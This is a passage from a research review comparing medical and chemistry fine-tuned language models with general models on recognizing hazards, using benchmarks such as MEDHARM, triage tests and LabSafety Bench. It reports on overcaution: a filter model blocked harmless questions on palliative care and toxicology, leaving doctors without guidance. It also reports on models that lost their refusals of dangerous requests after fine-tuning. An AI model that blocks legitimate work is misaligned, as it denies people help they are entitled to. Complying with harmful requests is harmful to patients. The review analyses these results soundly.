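where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0, the model learns only from the ordinary medical data. As ρ increases, unsafe behavior costs more during training, but the model learns less from the wider medical collection. Changing ρ shifted the balance between safety and medical ability in their experiments, as the formula would suggest.

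### Why some recipes keep more of the safety training

The content of the medical examples probably explains part of the variation. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade all 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in HealthCareMagic, a widely used collection of online medical consultations. It rated only 27.68% of the answers as relatively safe. A model that imitates the rest could learn habits such as overconfident diagnosis along with the medical facts.

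Nearly three quarters of the answers failed a grading standard from Corbeil and colleagues, whose rules for patient-facing models forbid recommending specific doses or acting as a licensed clinician. A real doctor can do both, so a failing answer may have been appropriate from a doctor who knew the patient but still be a poor example for a chatbot. This problem is particular to medicine, because the most authentic training data record doctors using an authority that the model does not have.

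Shi and colleagues made models' answers safer by choosing better training examples. They started with 25,000 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to be safer and clinicians had reviewed, then used these to find other examples that influenced training in the same direction. Their method raised the share of safe answers on the patient questions by 4.64 percentage points for a Llama model and 3.00 for a Qwen model, compared with the best rival method for choosing data. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the test answers agreed with the automated safety verdict in 88.8% of cases.

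How much the training changes the weights also seems to matter. Microsoft's MediPhi models began as five specialists in areas such as clinical text and guidelines. The developers blended each one back into the general model, Phi-3.5-mini, with the specialist making up 10% to 25% of the mixture. Four of the five blends stayed close to the general model's score on clinicians' harmful requests. The fifth, which specialized in medical codes, rose from 1.46 to 1.90. MediPhi-Instruct, which had further training on clinical tasks, reached 1.99.

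Preference training doesn't guarantee safety, because its effect depends on which answers the developers prefer. Shi and colleagues report that UltraMedical went through several rounds of preference training and still had one of the highest rates of unsafe answers on MEDHARM. If developers prefer the answers that best solve medical problems, the training doesn't specifically teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

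How much safety a model can lose in medical fine-tuning depends on its base model. UltraMedical was built on a version of Llama that already refused nearly all dangerous requests. Aloe-Beta-8B was built on the plain version, which had no safety training and gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the queries. Aloe's developers included safety-focused medical examples in the training, and the rate fell to 23.9%. This is the clearest case of medical fine-tuning improving safety, but a hospital choosing a model would compare Aloe with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is free to download. Aloe's rate of unsafe answers was about 15 times that model's 1.6%.

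A second Aloe model, built from a plain Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 22.6% of the queries, almost the same as the Llama version. The general instruction-trained models from Meta and Alibaba were far apart, at 1.6% and 20.7% respectively. The Aloe recipe thus led to a similar result on both families, and whether it appears to reduce safety depends mostly on how well the developer had trained the general model to refuse unsafe requests.

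### Recognizing danger and refusing to help

Because recognition and refusal are separate abilities, a lower refusal rate does not by itself mean that a medical model has become worse at recognizing danger. The share of dangerous requests that a model handles safely, S, depends on both:

S = r × a + (1 − r) × b

In this equation, r is the share of dangerous requests that the model recognizes as dangerous, a is the share of recognized requests that it handles safely, and b is the share of unrecognized requests that it still handles safely, for example because it refuses almost everything.

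UltraMedical handled 38.8% of the MEDHARM queries safely. A model that never holds back on dangerous requests it fails to recognize could get this score by recognizing 97% of the dangerous requests and holding back on 40% of those (0.97 × 0.40 = 0.388), or by recognizing only 38.8% and refusing all of those. The first model might be excellent at catching a colleague's prescribing error, while the second would miss most dangers. MEDHARM measures only the final answers, so its scores can't be used to distinguish between the two.

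Other results suggest that much of the loss is in the model's willingness to refuse. In Keng and Sun's test, UltraMedical defined medical terms about as accurately as its general counterpart, but its rate of unsafe answers on MEDHARM was nearly 60 percentage points higher. Defining terms doesn't test whether a model recognizes a dangerous request, but a model that had lost enough medical understanding to explain that gap would probably have done worse on definitions too. The retraining by Han and colleagues increased refusals and also left medical knowledge nearly unchanged.

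*JMedEthicBench* reports that HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, answered 80.3% of questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam correctly, but only 36.1% of its conversations were free of answers with either of the two most harmful scores. In English, its exam score rose to 87.8% and the share of such conversations fell to 15.4%. All six medical models tested in both languages were less safe in English, including the four that scored higher on the English exam.

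More direct evidence comes from answers that object to a request and then help with it anyway. Corbeil and colleagues print replies from Phi-3.5-mini, a general model, and seven medical versions of it, called MediPhi, to a request about genetic testing of patients' samples without consent. All eight replies began with ethical objections. Phi-3.5-mini and one MediPhi model then outlined a hypothetical protocol for the testing, while most of the others described proper procedures instead. One request cannot establish how common this is, but the result fits those of *GrandGuard*, in which recognizing a risky prompt did not guarantee a safe answer.

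A model can also refuse dangerous requests without understanding them well. On MEDHARM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a lower rate of unsafe answers than GPT-5.5, which is far more capable and almost certainly knows much more medicine. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter filter that blocks requests it classifies as unsafe, blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries, a higher share than most of the chat models refused. It also blocked between 64 and 74 of 1,000 harmless medical questions (Li and colleagues give both numbers), including some about palliative care, sedation in intensive care and the teaching of toxicology.

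In those fields, discussing a danger is part of preventing it. Blocking a question doesn't protect a doctor who needs to know when a sedative will suppress breathing. Li and colleagues measured something close to this by scoring whether answers avoided harmful detail while still giving useful guidance. On the harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2% by itself and 1.3% behind the filter, because the filter replaced its explanations with a standard refusal. The filter slightly reduced the number of unsafe answers but made the system nearly useless for anyone who needed safer guidance.

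Results from other benchmarks also suggest that refusals can depend more on a request's wording than on its danger. Chen et al. (2025), in *CARES*, found that many leading models answered harmful medical requests that had been subtly reworded and refused safe ones that were phrased unusually. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, assembled 31,920 harmless but borderline health prompts to measure how often models refuse them and whether they can offer safe general guidance instead. To do well on such prompts, a model must distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, which is closer to recognizing hazards than refusing alone is.

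Medical training can improve this kind of judgment while weakening refusals. Med42 was somewhat more compliant with clinicians' harmful requests than its general counterpart, but it gave patients slightly safer answers. Corbeil and colleagues divided the patient questions into areas that depend heavily on knowledge, such as dangerous advice and misinformation, and areas that depend more on behavior, such as acting as a licensed doctor. Med42 improved in both, but MediPhi-Instruct improved only in the knowledge-heavy areas. These results are consistent with medical training supplying facts about danger without reliably teaching models how to act on them. However, Med42's average improvement was only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and a language model graded the answers.

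*Vertical Model Paradox* tested GPT-5.2 and 20 models from its researchers' own country on 39 high-stakes clinical prompts. Experts judged whether each answer met ethical standards. The 20 models, which were general-purpose, medical, search-based or built into larger platforms, met the standards 91.15% of the time overall, and the four types did not differ to a statistically significant degree (P = 0.0735). With about five models of each type, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the types are equally safe.

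The medical models did worst on professionalism and use of evidence, where they met the standard 78% of the time. Their answers tended to sound overconfident and to omit necessary warnings about scarce data or rare diseases. The "paradox" in the paper's title is this weakness in models made for medicine. Similar overconfidence appeared in two of the three matched pairs on patient advice described earlier. But this result rests on few prompts, since 39 spread evenly over five ethical dimensions would leave about eight for each. The medical models also differed from the others in more than their specialty. Even so, omitting a warning to a patient with a rare disease is an error in legitimate care, and training a model to refuse malicious requests would not correct it.

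## When does training or design aimed at the hazard itself help, and what does it cost?

Some developers have trained or designed medical models to address the dangers of ordinary care, whereas safety training teaches models to refuse malicious requests and much medical fine-tuning teaches them to answer exam questions. For example, developers have designed a model to meet safety requirements and trained another on records of which patients died. This work has produced some of the largest leads of specialized systems over general models, although one of those leads comes from a study by the winning model's own developer.

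### MedGPT and its developer's benchmark

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, compared MedGPT, a medical model from the Beijing company Medlinker, with five general-purpose models. Thirty-two specialist physicians developed and reviewed 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 clinical departments. The questions cover 30 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. Seventeen criteria concern safety, and the other 13 concern effectiveness, such as correct diagnosis. Some safety criteria are all or nothing; for example, an answer that recommends codeine for a young child scores zero.

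MedGPT scored 91.2% on safety and 86.1% on effectiveness. It scored 19.8% higher than the second-best model on safety and 15.3% higher overall. All five general models scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. The table gives scores out of 100 on selected criteria for MedGPT and four of the general models.

| Criterion | MedGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
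| Fatal drug interactions | 99 | 64 | 67 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe allergies in the history | 91 | 61 | 48 | 39 | 11 |
| Drug doses | 77 | 76 | 51 | 45 | 35 |
| Not discouraging essential vaccines | 84 | 80 | 96 | 64 | 36 |
| Diagnosing common conditions | 90 | 86 | 76 | 55 | 10 |
| Appropriate laboratory tests and scans | 80 | 74 | 75 | 60 | 33 |

MedGPT scored nearly the same as DeepSeek-R1 on doses and common diagnoses but much higher on interactions and allergies. Wang and colleagues say only that its developers designed it to address safety requirements in healthcare, which does not explain why its lead varied so much between criteria.

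Nine of the study's authors work for Medlinker, as the paper discloses, including the first author and all four people who drafted the paper. Employees also helped run the experiment and analyze the data. Physicians from many hospitals worked on the questions, which gives the benchmark some independence. But a company that helps choose the criteria can train its model toward them without intending to cheat.

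Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are another reason for caution. A leading general model of early 2025 could diagnose more than a tenth of common conditions, so the question format, the language or the grading probably lowered its scores. The same problem could have lowered the other general models' scores less noticeably.

DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own, so any bias toward itself would have narrowed MedGPT's lead. A structured prompt significantly raised DeepSeek-R1's safety score on a sample of 60 cases. Wang and colleagues did not compare MedGPT with a base model, so its lead could come from its weights, its instructions or both.

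A single good answer also overstates how safe these models are. When each model answered the same 60 cases ten times, MedGPT's worst answer to each case scored, on average, about a third below its normal score. DeepSeek-R1's worst answers averaged about 40 out of 100.

### Learning from what happened to patients

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of small models from NYU Langone Health, and its results favor specialist models. Eric Oermann, a senior author, also took part in the Nature Medicine study that ranked general models above clinical tools. The researchers trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospital system's own notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text, then fine-tuned it on notes labeled with the outcomes that followed.

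The models had to predict five outcomes. Two of them, death in the hospital and readmission within 30 days, were direct risks to the patient. The other three were length of stay, the burden of chronic illness and whether an insurer would deny the claim. The researchers tested the models on notes from 2024, later than any in the fine-tuning data.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For deaths, it is

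AUROC = P(risk score of a patient who died > risk score of a patient who survived)

where the two patients are chosen at random and ties count as half. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can't improve its score by raising every patient's estimated risk. A high AUROC is therefore evidence of discrimination, meaning the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

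The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat every general model without task training, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, on all five outcomes. Its lead over the best general model was smallest for deaths, the most serious patient risk, at 1.66 percentage points, because the general models already predicted deaths well, with a best score of 94.2%. The lead was largest for insurance denials, at 23.66 points. On readmission, Lang1 reached 77%, at least about five points above any of these general models.

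Fine-tuning on the outcomes explains much of this lead. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 scored 48% on readmission and 56% on deaths, close to guessing, even though it had read millions of hospital notes. After it, Lang1 still beat general models fine-tuned on the same outcomes, including one with 70 billion parameters, but by a smaller margin of 3.64 to 6.75 points. The 70-billion-parameter model received a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, because full fine-tuning needed too much memory.

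Local records can help because they connect how doctors at one hospital describe a patient with what later happened to that patient. A journal article may report that heart failure raises the risk of readmission, but it won't show which phrases in a particular hospital's discharge notes tend to precede readmission. In a talk about the work, Jiang conjectured that the internet lacks the specialized knowledge these tasks need. NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* reports that the performance of NYUTron, Lang1's predecessor, dropped between the system's Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, which serve different patients, and recovered after local fine-tuning.

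Some of what Lang1 learned carries over to other hospitals. After fine-tuning on NYU readmissions, it scored 66.4% on readmissions at a Boston hospital, compared with 67.7% after fine-tuning on that hospital's own data.

Developers can also adapt a general model to local records by adding a component trained on outcomes. In *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, general models converted patient records into lists of numbers, which separate prediction models used. This approach matched or modestly exceeded a model built for health records on some tasks, though it needed much more computation. Outcome data may therefore matter more than whether the underlying model is a specialist.

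Training the one-billion-parameter Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing, which a large hospital system can afford. Training on one outcome can also make the model worse at predicting another. Fine-tuning Lang1 only on insurance denials lowered its score for predicting deaths from 56% to 30%, so it usually rated a patient who died as being at lower risk than one who survived. Training on all five outcomes together avoided this and raised the score for deaths to 95%.

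Predicting death is also only part of recognizing a hazard. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high risk of dying still has to find out whether the cause is an infection, a drug or something untreatable.

### Clean evidence compared with size and retrieval

A retrieval tool is meant to supply the missing information when someone asks a question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this could help. It tested 34 downloadable models, from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

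In the clean-evidence condition, each question came with a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the right answer. Another condition added one distracting sentence to that explanation. Two conditions used passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. One retrieved them with a single search, and the other searched in several steps and wrote a report. In the "maximum context" condition, the researchers filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit.

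The table shows averages over the 34 models. Confident high-risk errors are harmful wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The last column shows high-risk errors as a share of all errors.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors | Share of errors that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
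| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence and a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |

Clean evidence cut high-risk errors by more than three quarters, while a single search cut them by a fifth. But no hospital can supply clean evidence in this form, because someone would have to know the answer in advance. The clean-evidence result is an upper limit on what a perfect library and search could achieve, and both search methods fell far short of it.

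The last column also qualifies the study's title. With clean evidence, dangerous errors fell almost exactly in step with errors in general, so safety and accuracy improved together. The two diverged slightly when the search method changed. The multi-step process gave more right answers than the single search but also more dangerous wrong ones, and the models held to those dangerous answers more consistently.

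The effect of model size is harder to assess. Wind and colleagues found that the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. However, two of the six conditions included an explanation of the right answer, so the 45% overstates how much the condition would matter in a choice between products. The models also differed in age, design and training, so the researchers did not isolate the effect of size or fit a scaling law. Asking eight of the models the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer changed the rate of high-risk errors by at most half a percentage point.

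The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on who judged the danger. A second radiologist labeled all the answers independently and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. But the fall from 12.0% to 2.6% is probably too large to be due to the choice of labels, since total errors fell by about the same proportion.

### Missed emergencies and unnecessary ones

Triage errors can show whether a safer system is simply sending more people to a doctor, which multiple-choice errors can't. Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and it is easy to count how often a system rates the urgency too low (under-triage) or too high (over-triage).

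*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product days after its January 2026 launch. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller general-purpose model. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and gender to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to recommend that the patient stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

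ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, or 51.6%. Those 64 answers came from only two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. During peer review, the team added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health missed none of these in 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate would be 17%. A referee also pointed out in the study's peer-review file that the 960 prompts make the test look more varied than it was.

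In some errors, the system recognized a danger but failed to act on it. One answer identified the pattern as early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The prompt may have contributed. It demanded a single letter and did not allow clarifying questions, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this exam-like format affected the result.

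In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) then gave the original cases to OpenEvidence, the retrieval tool for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. The table compares the two systems, excluding home cases for which OpenEvidence declined to choose a level.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
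| with objective data | 56.2% | 0% |
| with symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Home cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| with objective data | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| with symptoms only | 95.3% | 78.7% |

OpenEvidence's rate of over-triage, or sending home cases to a doctor, was only about three points higher, which suggests that it was not simply more cautious. The results are less clear when broken down by the information provided. With symptoms only, OpenEvidence made fewer errors of both kinds, which suggests that it was better at telling the cases apart. With objective data, it caught every emergency but over-triaged far more home cases, which could partly reflect a lower threshold for concern.

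OpenEvidence was correct on 71.3% of the 449 clear cases it answered, compared with 66.2% of all 480 for ChatGPT Health. If the 31 cases OpenEvidence declined are counted as wrong, its accuracy falls to about 67%, so the systems differed mainly in which patients they got wrong. OpenEvidence declined only nonurgent cases without objective data, so leaving those cases out of its score didn't leave out any missed emergencies.

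The two tests are more comparable than most pairs of studies because they used the same cases and the research teams overlapped. But Jia and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with ChatGPT Health's earlier results instead of running the two side by side. The prompts were written as if by patients, although OpenEvidence is for physicians. The emergency comparison rests on only two illnesses, and neither system shows how a frontier model performs when used directly. The results are good evidence that OpenEvidence handled these cases more safely, but weak evidence about retrieval tools and general models as groups.

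### How the penalty for a miss changes the ranking

A single score for triage has to assign a penalty for missing an emergency. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* from Cortico, a company that builds clinical software, has explicit penalties. It uses 900 artificial patients, 640 with a serious condition and 260 without. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious patient, and 1 point for flagging a serious patient for the wrong serious condition or flagging a harmless case.

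Serious and harmless cases each count for half of the total, so the average cost is

cost = ½ × (7 × miss rate + wrong-condition rate) + ½ × false-alarm rate

A perfect model scores 100, and a policy of flagging everyone for a possible heart attack scores 0. That policy misses nobody, but it names the wrong condition for 74% of the serious patients and flags every harmless case, so its cost is about 0.87. Other costs convert to scores as

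score = 100 × (1 − cost ÷ 0.87)

Suppose model A misses 2% of patients with serious conditions and flags 40% of harmless cases, while model B misses 8% and flags 20%. Neither names the wrong condition, so their scores depend on the penalties for misses and false alarms.

| Penalty for a miss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 84 |
| 7 | 69 | 56 |
| 20 | 54 | −3 |

Model B ranks first until the penalty for a miss reaches about 3.3 times the penalty for a false alarm, after which A ranks first. Neither model's behavior changes between the rows. At a miss penalty of 20, B does worse than flagging everyone for a heart attack.

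The ranking depends on the mix of patients as well as the penalty for a miss. In a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have a serious condition, A would miss one and raise 380 false alarms, while B would miss four and raise 190. If a miss still counts as much as seven false alarms, B now ranks first, with a total penalty of 218 to A's 387. A hospital should therefore recalculate the ranking using its own mix of patients and its own view of how bad a miss is.

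General-purpose models lead the leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. Three of these five models also helped write the scoring rules or the medical reference behind them. In a literature review done with help from AI models, Cortico judged that about two thirds of the answers penalized under the earlier scoring were safe. It then changed the answer key by correcting or removing the disputed cases.

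### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

*ReMedi* (2026), a study of predictions from hospital records, gives an extreme example of a model that catches nearly every case but also raises nearly as many false alarms as it can. When asked directly which patients would die, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 99.6% of those who died and 99.2% of those who survived. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B flagged 62.5% of those who died and 40.0% of those who survived. HuatuoGPT missed far more of the deaths, but its warnings distinguished the two groups somewhat, while Gemini's barely did. Neither model would be much use to a doctor.

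Gemini was better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. It flagged 83.5% of the patients who died and 41.1% of those who survived. The same change made its readmission predictions much worse, so a hospital can't assume that a prompt that helps identify patients at risk of one danger will do the same for another.

A safeguard built for a specific danger can also fail to appear more often when that danger is greater. ChatGPT Health has a message that directs people at risk of suicide to crisis services. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) about people with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, the group at highest risk, and in 25 of 128 answers (20%) about people at lower risk. In one high-risk scenario, the message always appeared when the prompt described only symptoms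 and never appeared when the prompt also included laboratory results and vital signs.

Lang1 provides the clearest evidence of better discrimination because its gain was in AUROC, which a lower threshold cannot raise. Clean evidence also improved discrimination, since the models chose the right answer far more often. The evidence for MedGPT is weaker. It chose appropriate tests at least as well as the general models, which suggests that it did not gain safety by ordering every test, but Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. OpenEvidence's triage results probably reflect both better discrimination and a lower threshold.

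Lang1's fine-tuning and the clean-evidence experiment both supplied information tied to the particular decision, either as labeled outcomes or as a relevant explanation. General exposure to medical text was not enough for Lang1, which scored near chance before fine-tuning. It is unclear whether MedGPT's design supplied anything similar. This kind of information is expensive to collect and may help only with the dangers it covers. To find out whether a new system has learned to recognize a danger, a hospital would need to compare it with a general model at the same false-alarm rate, using patients similar to the hospital's own.

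## Do chemistry models recognize laboratory dangers better than general models?

There is less evidence for chemistry than for medicine, and it gives little reason to think that chemistry models recognize laboratory dangers better than general models. In the most closely matched pair, the chemistry model and its general counterpart scored almost the same on a laboratory safety exam, and leading general models scored far higher than both. But an exam tests only part of the ability to recognize dangers, and no published study appears to have compared a matched pair on realistic laboratory scenarios.

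*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of graduate student researchers at the University of Notre Dame. More than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions.

### How harmless steps become dangerous together

Suppose a student tidying a laboratory puts a bottle of an oxidizer on the same shelf as a flammable solvent. An oxidizer helps other materials burn, often by supplying oxygen. Both bottles are sealed and correctly labeled, and either could be stored safely on a different shelf. If both leak, the chemicals can start a fire or make one much harder to put out. A model that checks the storage plan one bottle at a time may miss this danger.

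The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of bottles. A shelf with n bottles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so 20 bottles make 190.

Scaling up a familiar procedure can make it dangerous even if its steps stay the same. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses much of it through the surface of the vessel. If a flask is made ten times as large in every dimension, its volume grows 1,000-fold but its surface only 100-fold. Each square centimeter then has to carry away ten times as much heat, so a mixture that stays cool in a test tube may overheat in a large vessel.

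Ventilation, equipment and disposal raise similar problems. Warming a solvent may be routine in a working fume hood but can fill the room with vapor on an open bench. A waste container may be suitable for either of two liquids but not for both together. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 accident at GMFC Labs in Visakhapatnam, India, where static electricity built up and an ethanol pipeline exploded. Preventing it would have required thinking of the static charge as well as knowing that ethanol burns. Zhou and colleagues argue that laboratory accidents often come from poor handling, misused equipment or a failed emergency response, even when people know what a substance can do.

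### LabSafety Bench

To test whether models recognize laboratory dangers, Zhou and colleagues compiled 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 scenarios set in biology, chemistry and physics labs. GPT-4o drafted most of the material from official safety guidance, and scientists corrected it.

Each scenario had two kinds of open-ended question. For hazard identification, a model had to list the dangers present even when everyone works correctly, the problems that misused equipment could cause, the effects on the laboratory environment and the most likely accidents. For consequence identification, it had to predict the results of a particular unsafe action. Another model, o3-mini, then checked what share of the answer key's points each response covered. The researchers reviewed more than 200 of its judgments and found no mistakes.

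They tested 19 models, all from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice with images | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Identifying hazards in scenarios | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |
| Predicting consequences in scenarios | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |

No model reached 70% on hazard identification, and the best score was about 19 points below the best multiple-choice score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option question and almost nothing on an open one, and a model that names two of three listed hazards scores 67%. But the open format can't explain the whole gap, since the best model predicted consequences about as well as GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. The hazard questions required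 models to find the dangers themselves, while the consequence questions pointed to a specific unsafe action.

In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o described the fire risk in three ways but left out burns and the health effects of breathing the vapor. The models did worst on improper use of equipment, the hazard that depends most on what people do, averaging 52.91% compared with 70.31% for the most common hazards.

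The hazard score measures the share of real hazards a model names but doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model could raise its score by writing a longer list. This is partly why GPT-4o-mini came first. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini consistently outscored it. The questions also asked for hazards directly, so the results don't show whether a model would mention one while helping with something else.

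Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger or newer models are not reliably safer in the laboratory. Their length experiment weakens this conclusion for the GPT models, where the smaller model's lead disappeared. But a smaller Mistral model still outperformed a larger one, so size did not guarantee a better result.

Training on hazard questions did help a small model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on half of the text questions and scenario questions and tested it on the rest. Training on each type of question raised scores on that type by about 5% to 10%, and the small model nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on hazard identification. Training on hazard identification also improved its predictions of consequences, even more than training on consequence prediction did.

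This result resembles Lang1's in medicine, where training on the outcome of interest helped much more than exposure to medical text. But GPT-4o wrote the training answers for the scenarios to cover every point in the answer key, so the small model may have learned to write fuller lists as well as to notice more hazards. The training material was also about laboratory safety, whereas most chemistry models learn from research papers and questions about molecules.

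### Chemistry models on a laboratory safety exam

*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared chemistry models directly with general ones. Its tests included a laboratory safety exam from Zhejiang University, with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The table pairs three chemistry models with related general models.

| Chemistry model | General model | Chemistry model's score | General model's score |
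|---|---|---|---|
| MolInst-Llama3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| ChemDFM-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.9% | 35.9% |
| LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.4% | 55.7% |

MolInst and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are the best-matched pair because MolInst's developers started from the Llama model. The percentages are consistent with a set of 237 scored questions, in which case MolInst's lead would be a single question. With three worked examples in the prompt, the general model scored 71.8% and MolInst 68.9%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The chemistry training apparently made no difference to this kind of safety knowledge.

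ChemDFM has a large lead over its general counterpart. According to *Developing ChemDFM as a large language foundation model for chemistry* (2024), its developers continued a general model's pretraining on chemistry and then trained it to follow instructions. Feng, Ding and colleagues report that it was trained on 34 billion tokens of scientific text. However, they say it was built on Llama-13B, not on the Llama 2 chat model in the table. That chat model also did unusually badly, scoring about 20 points below the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, possibly because it had trouble giving its answers in the required form. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is smaller than ChemDFM and has no special chemistry training, beat ChemDFM by almost eight points.

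LlaSMol shows that a model can improve at chemistry and get worse at laboratory safety. It was trained on tasks such as generating a molecule from a description, on which it scored 0.68 out of 1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.13. On the safety exam, however, LlaSMol scored about half as much as Mistral-7B-Instruct. Feng, Ding and colleagues suggest that narrow training may have overfitted some of the scientific models. LlaSMol may therefore have lost the ability to answer ordinary exam questions, whether or not it also lost safety knowledge.

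A developer's own chemistry results can also be a poor guide to how well its model recognizes laboratory dangers. *ChemLLM* (2024) reports chemistry ability comparable to GPT-4's, but the 20-billion-parameter version of ChemLLM scored 46.8% on the laboratory exam, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 77.6% and GPT-4o 85.2%. A laboratory in 2024 would therefore have done better to consult one of these general models, although they are probably much larger, so the gap does not isolate the effect of chemistry training. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) notes that ChemLLM's development neglected safety, which may partly explain its lower score.

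Chemistry training may help more with judging a substance than with judging a procedure. On questions about whether molecules were toxic, MolInst scored 33.3% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 26.8%, while ChemDFM scored 37.4% and its general-purpose counterpart 27.6%. But with three worked examples, MolInst rose to 57.5% and Llama to 55.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6. Llama's lower initial score therefore seems to reflect unfamiliarity with the task more than a lack of knowledge about toxic molecules.

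### Safe handling and refusal

The same study also tested refusal, and the matched pair differed sharply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 43.6% of harmful chemistry questions, while MolInst refused only 1.5%. Since the two models had nearly identical scores on the safety exam, the chemistry training seems to have removed refusals without removing knowledge of safe handling, much as some medical training did. GPT-4o also refused only 1.5% of the harmful questions but had the highest exam score of all the models, so a low refusal rate did not mean that a model knew little about working safely.

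The same distinction matters when interpreting ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark by Mirza and colleagues that includes questions on toxicity and safety. (ChemLLM's developers gave their own, unrelated benchmark the same name.) *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts accuracy on these questions as a sign of greater risk, because knowing what makes a chemical dangerous could help someone misuse it. That knowledge could also help a student store the chemical properly. A high score on these questions is therefore evidence only of knowledge.

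*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests safe handling and misuse in separate parts. Two parts consist of yes-or-no questions about the properties of hazardous chemicals and the precautions they require. The third mainly tests whether a model will help someone make controlled substances. The researchers tested only general-purpose models, so the benchmark has not yet shown whether chemistry models do better on any part.

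### What a hazard lookup can and cannot find

The handling questions in ChemSafetyBench come from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international scheme that sorts chemicals into classes such as flammable or acutely toxic. One question is whether fire-resistant gloves are advisable when working with diethyl ether. The correct answer is yes, because diethyl ether is classed as flammable.

The models did badly, and even GPT-4o was not far above guessing. Vicuna-7B, a small general model, had a surprisingly high F1, which Han, Tang and colleagues attribute to biased guessing. A simple case shows how that can happen. If half of the correct answers are yes, a model that always says yes has a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives

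F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

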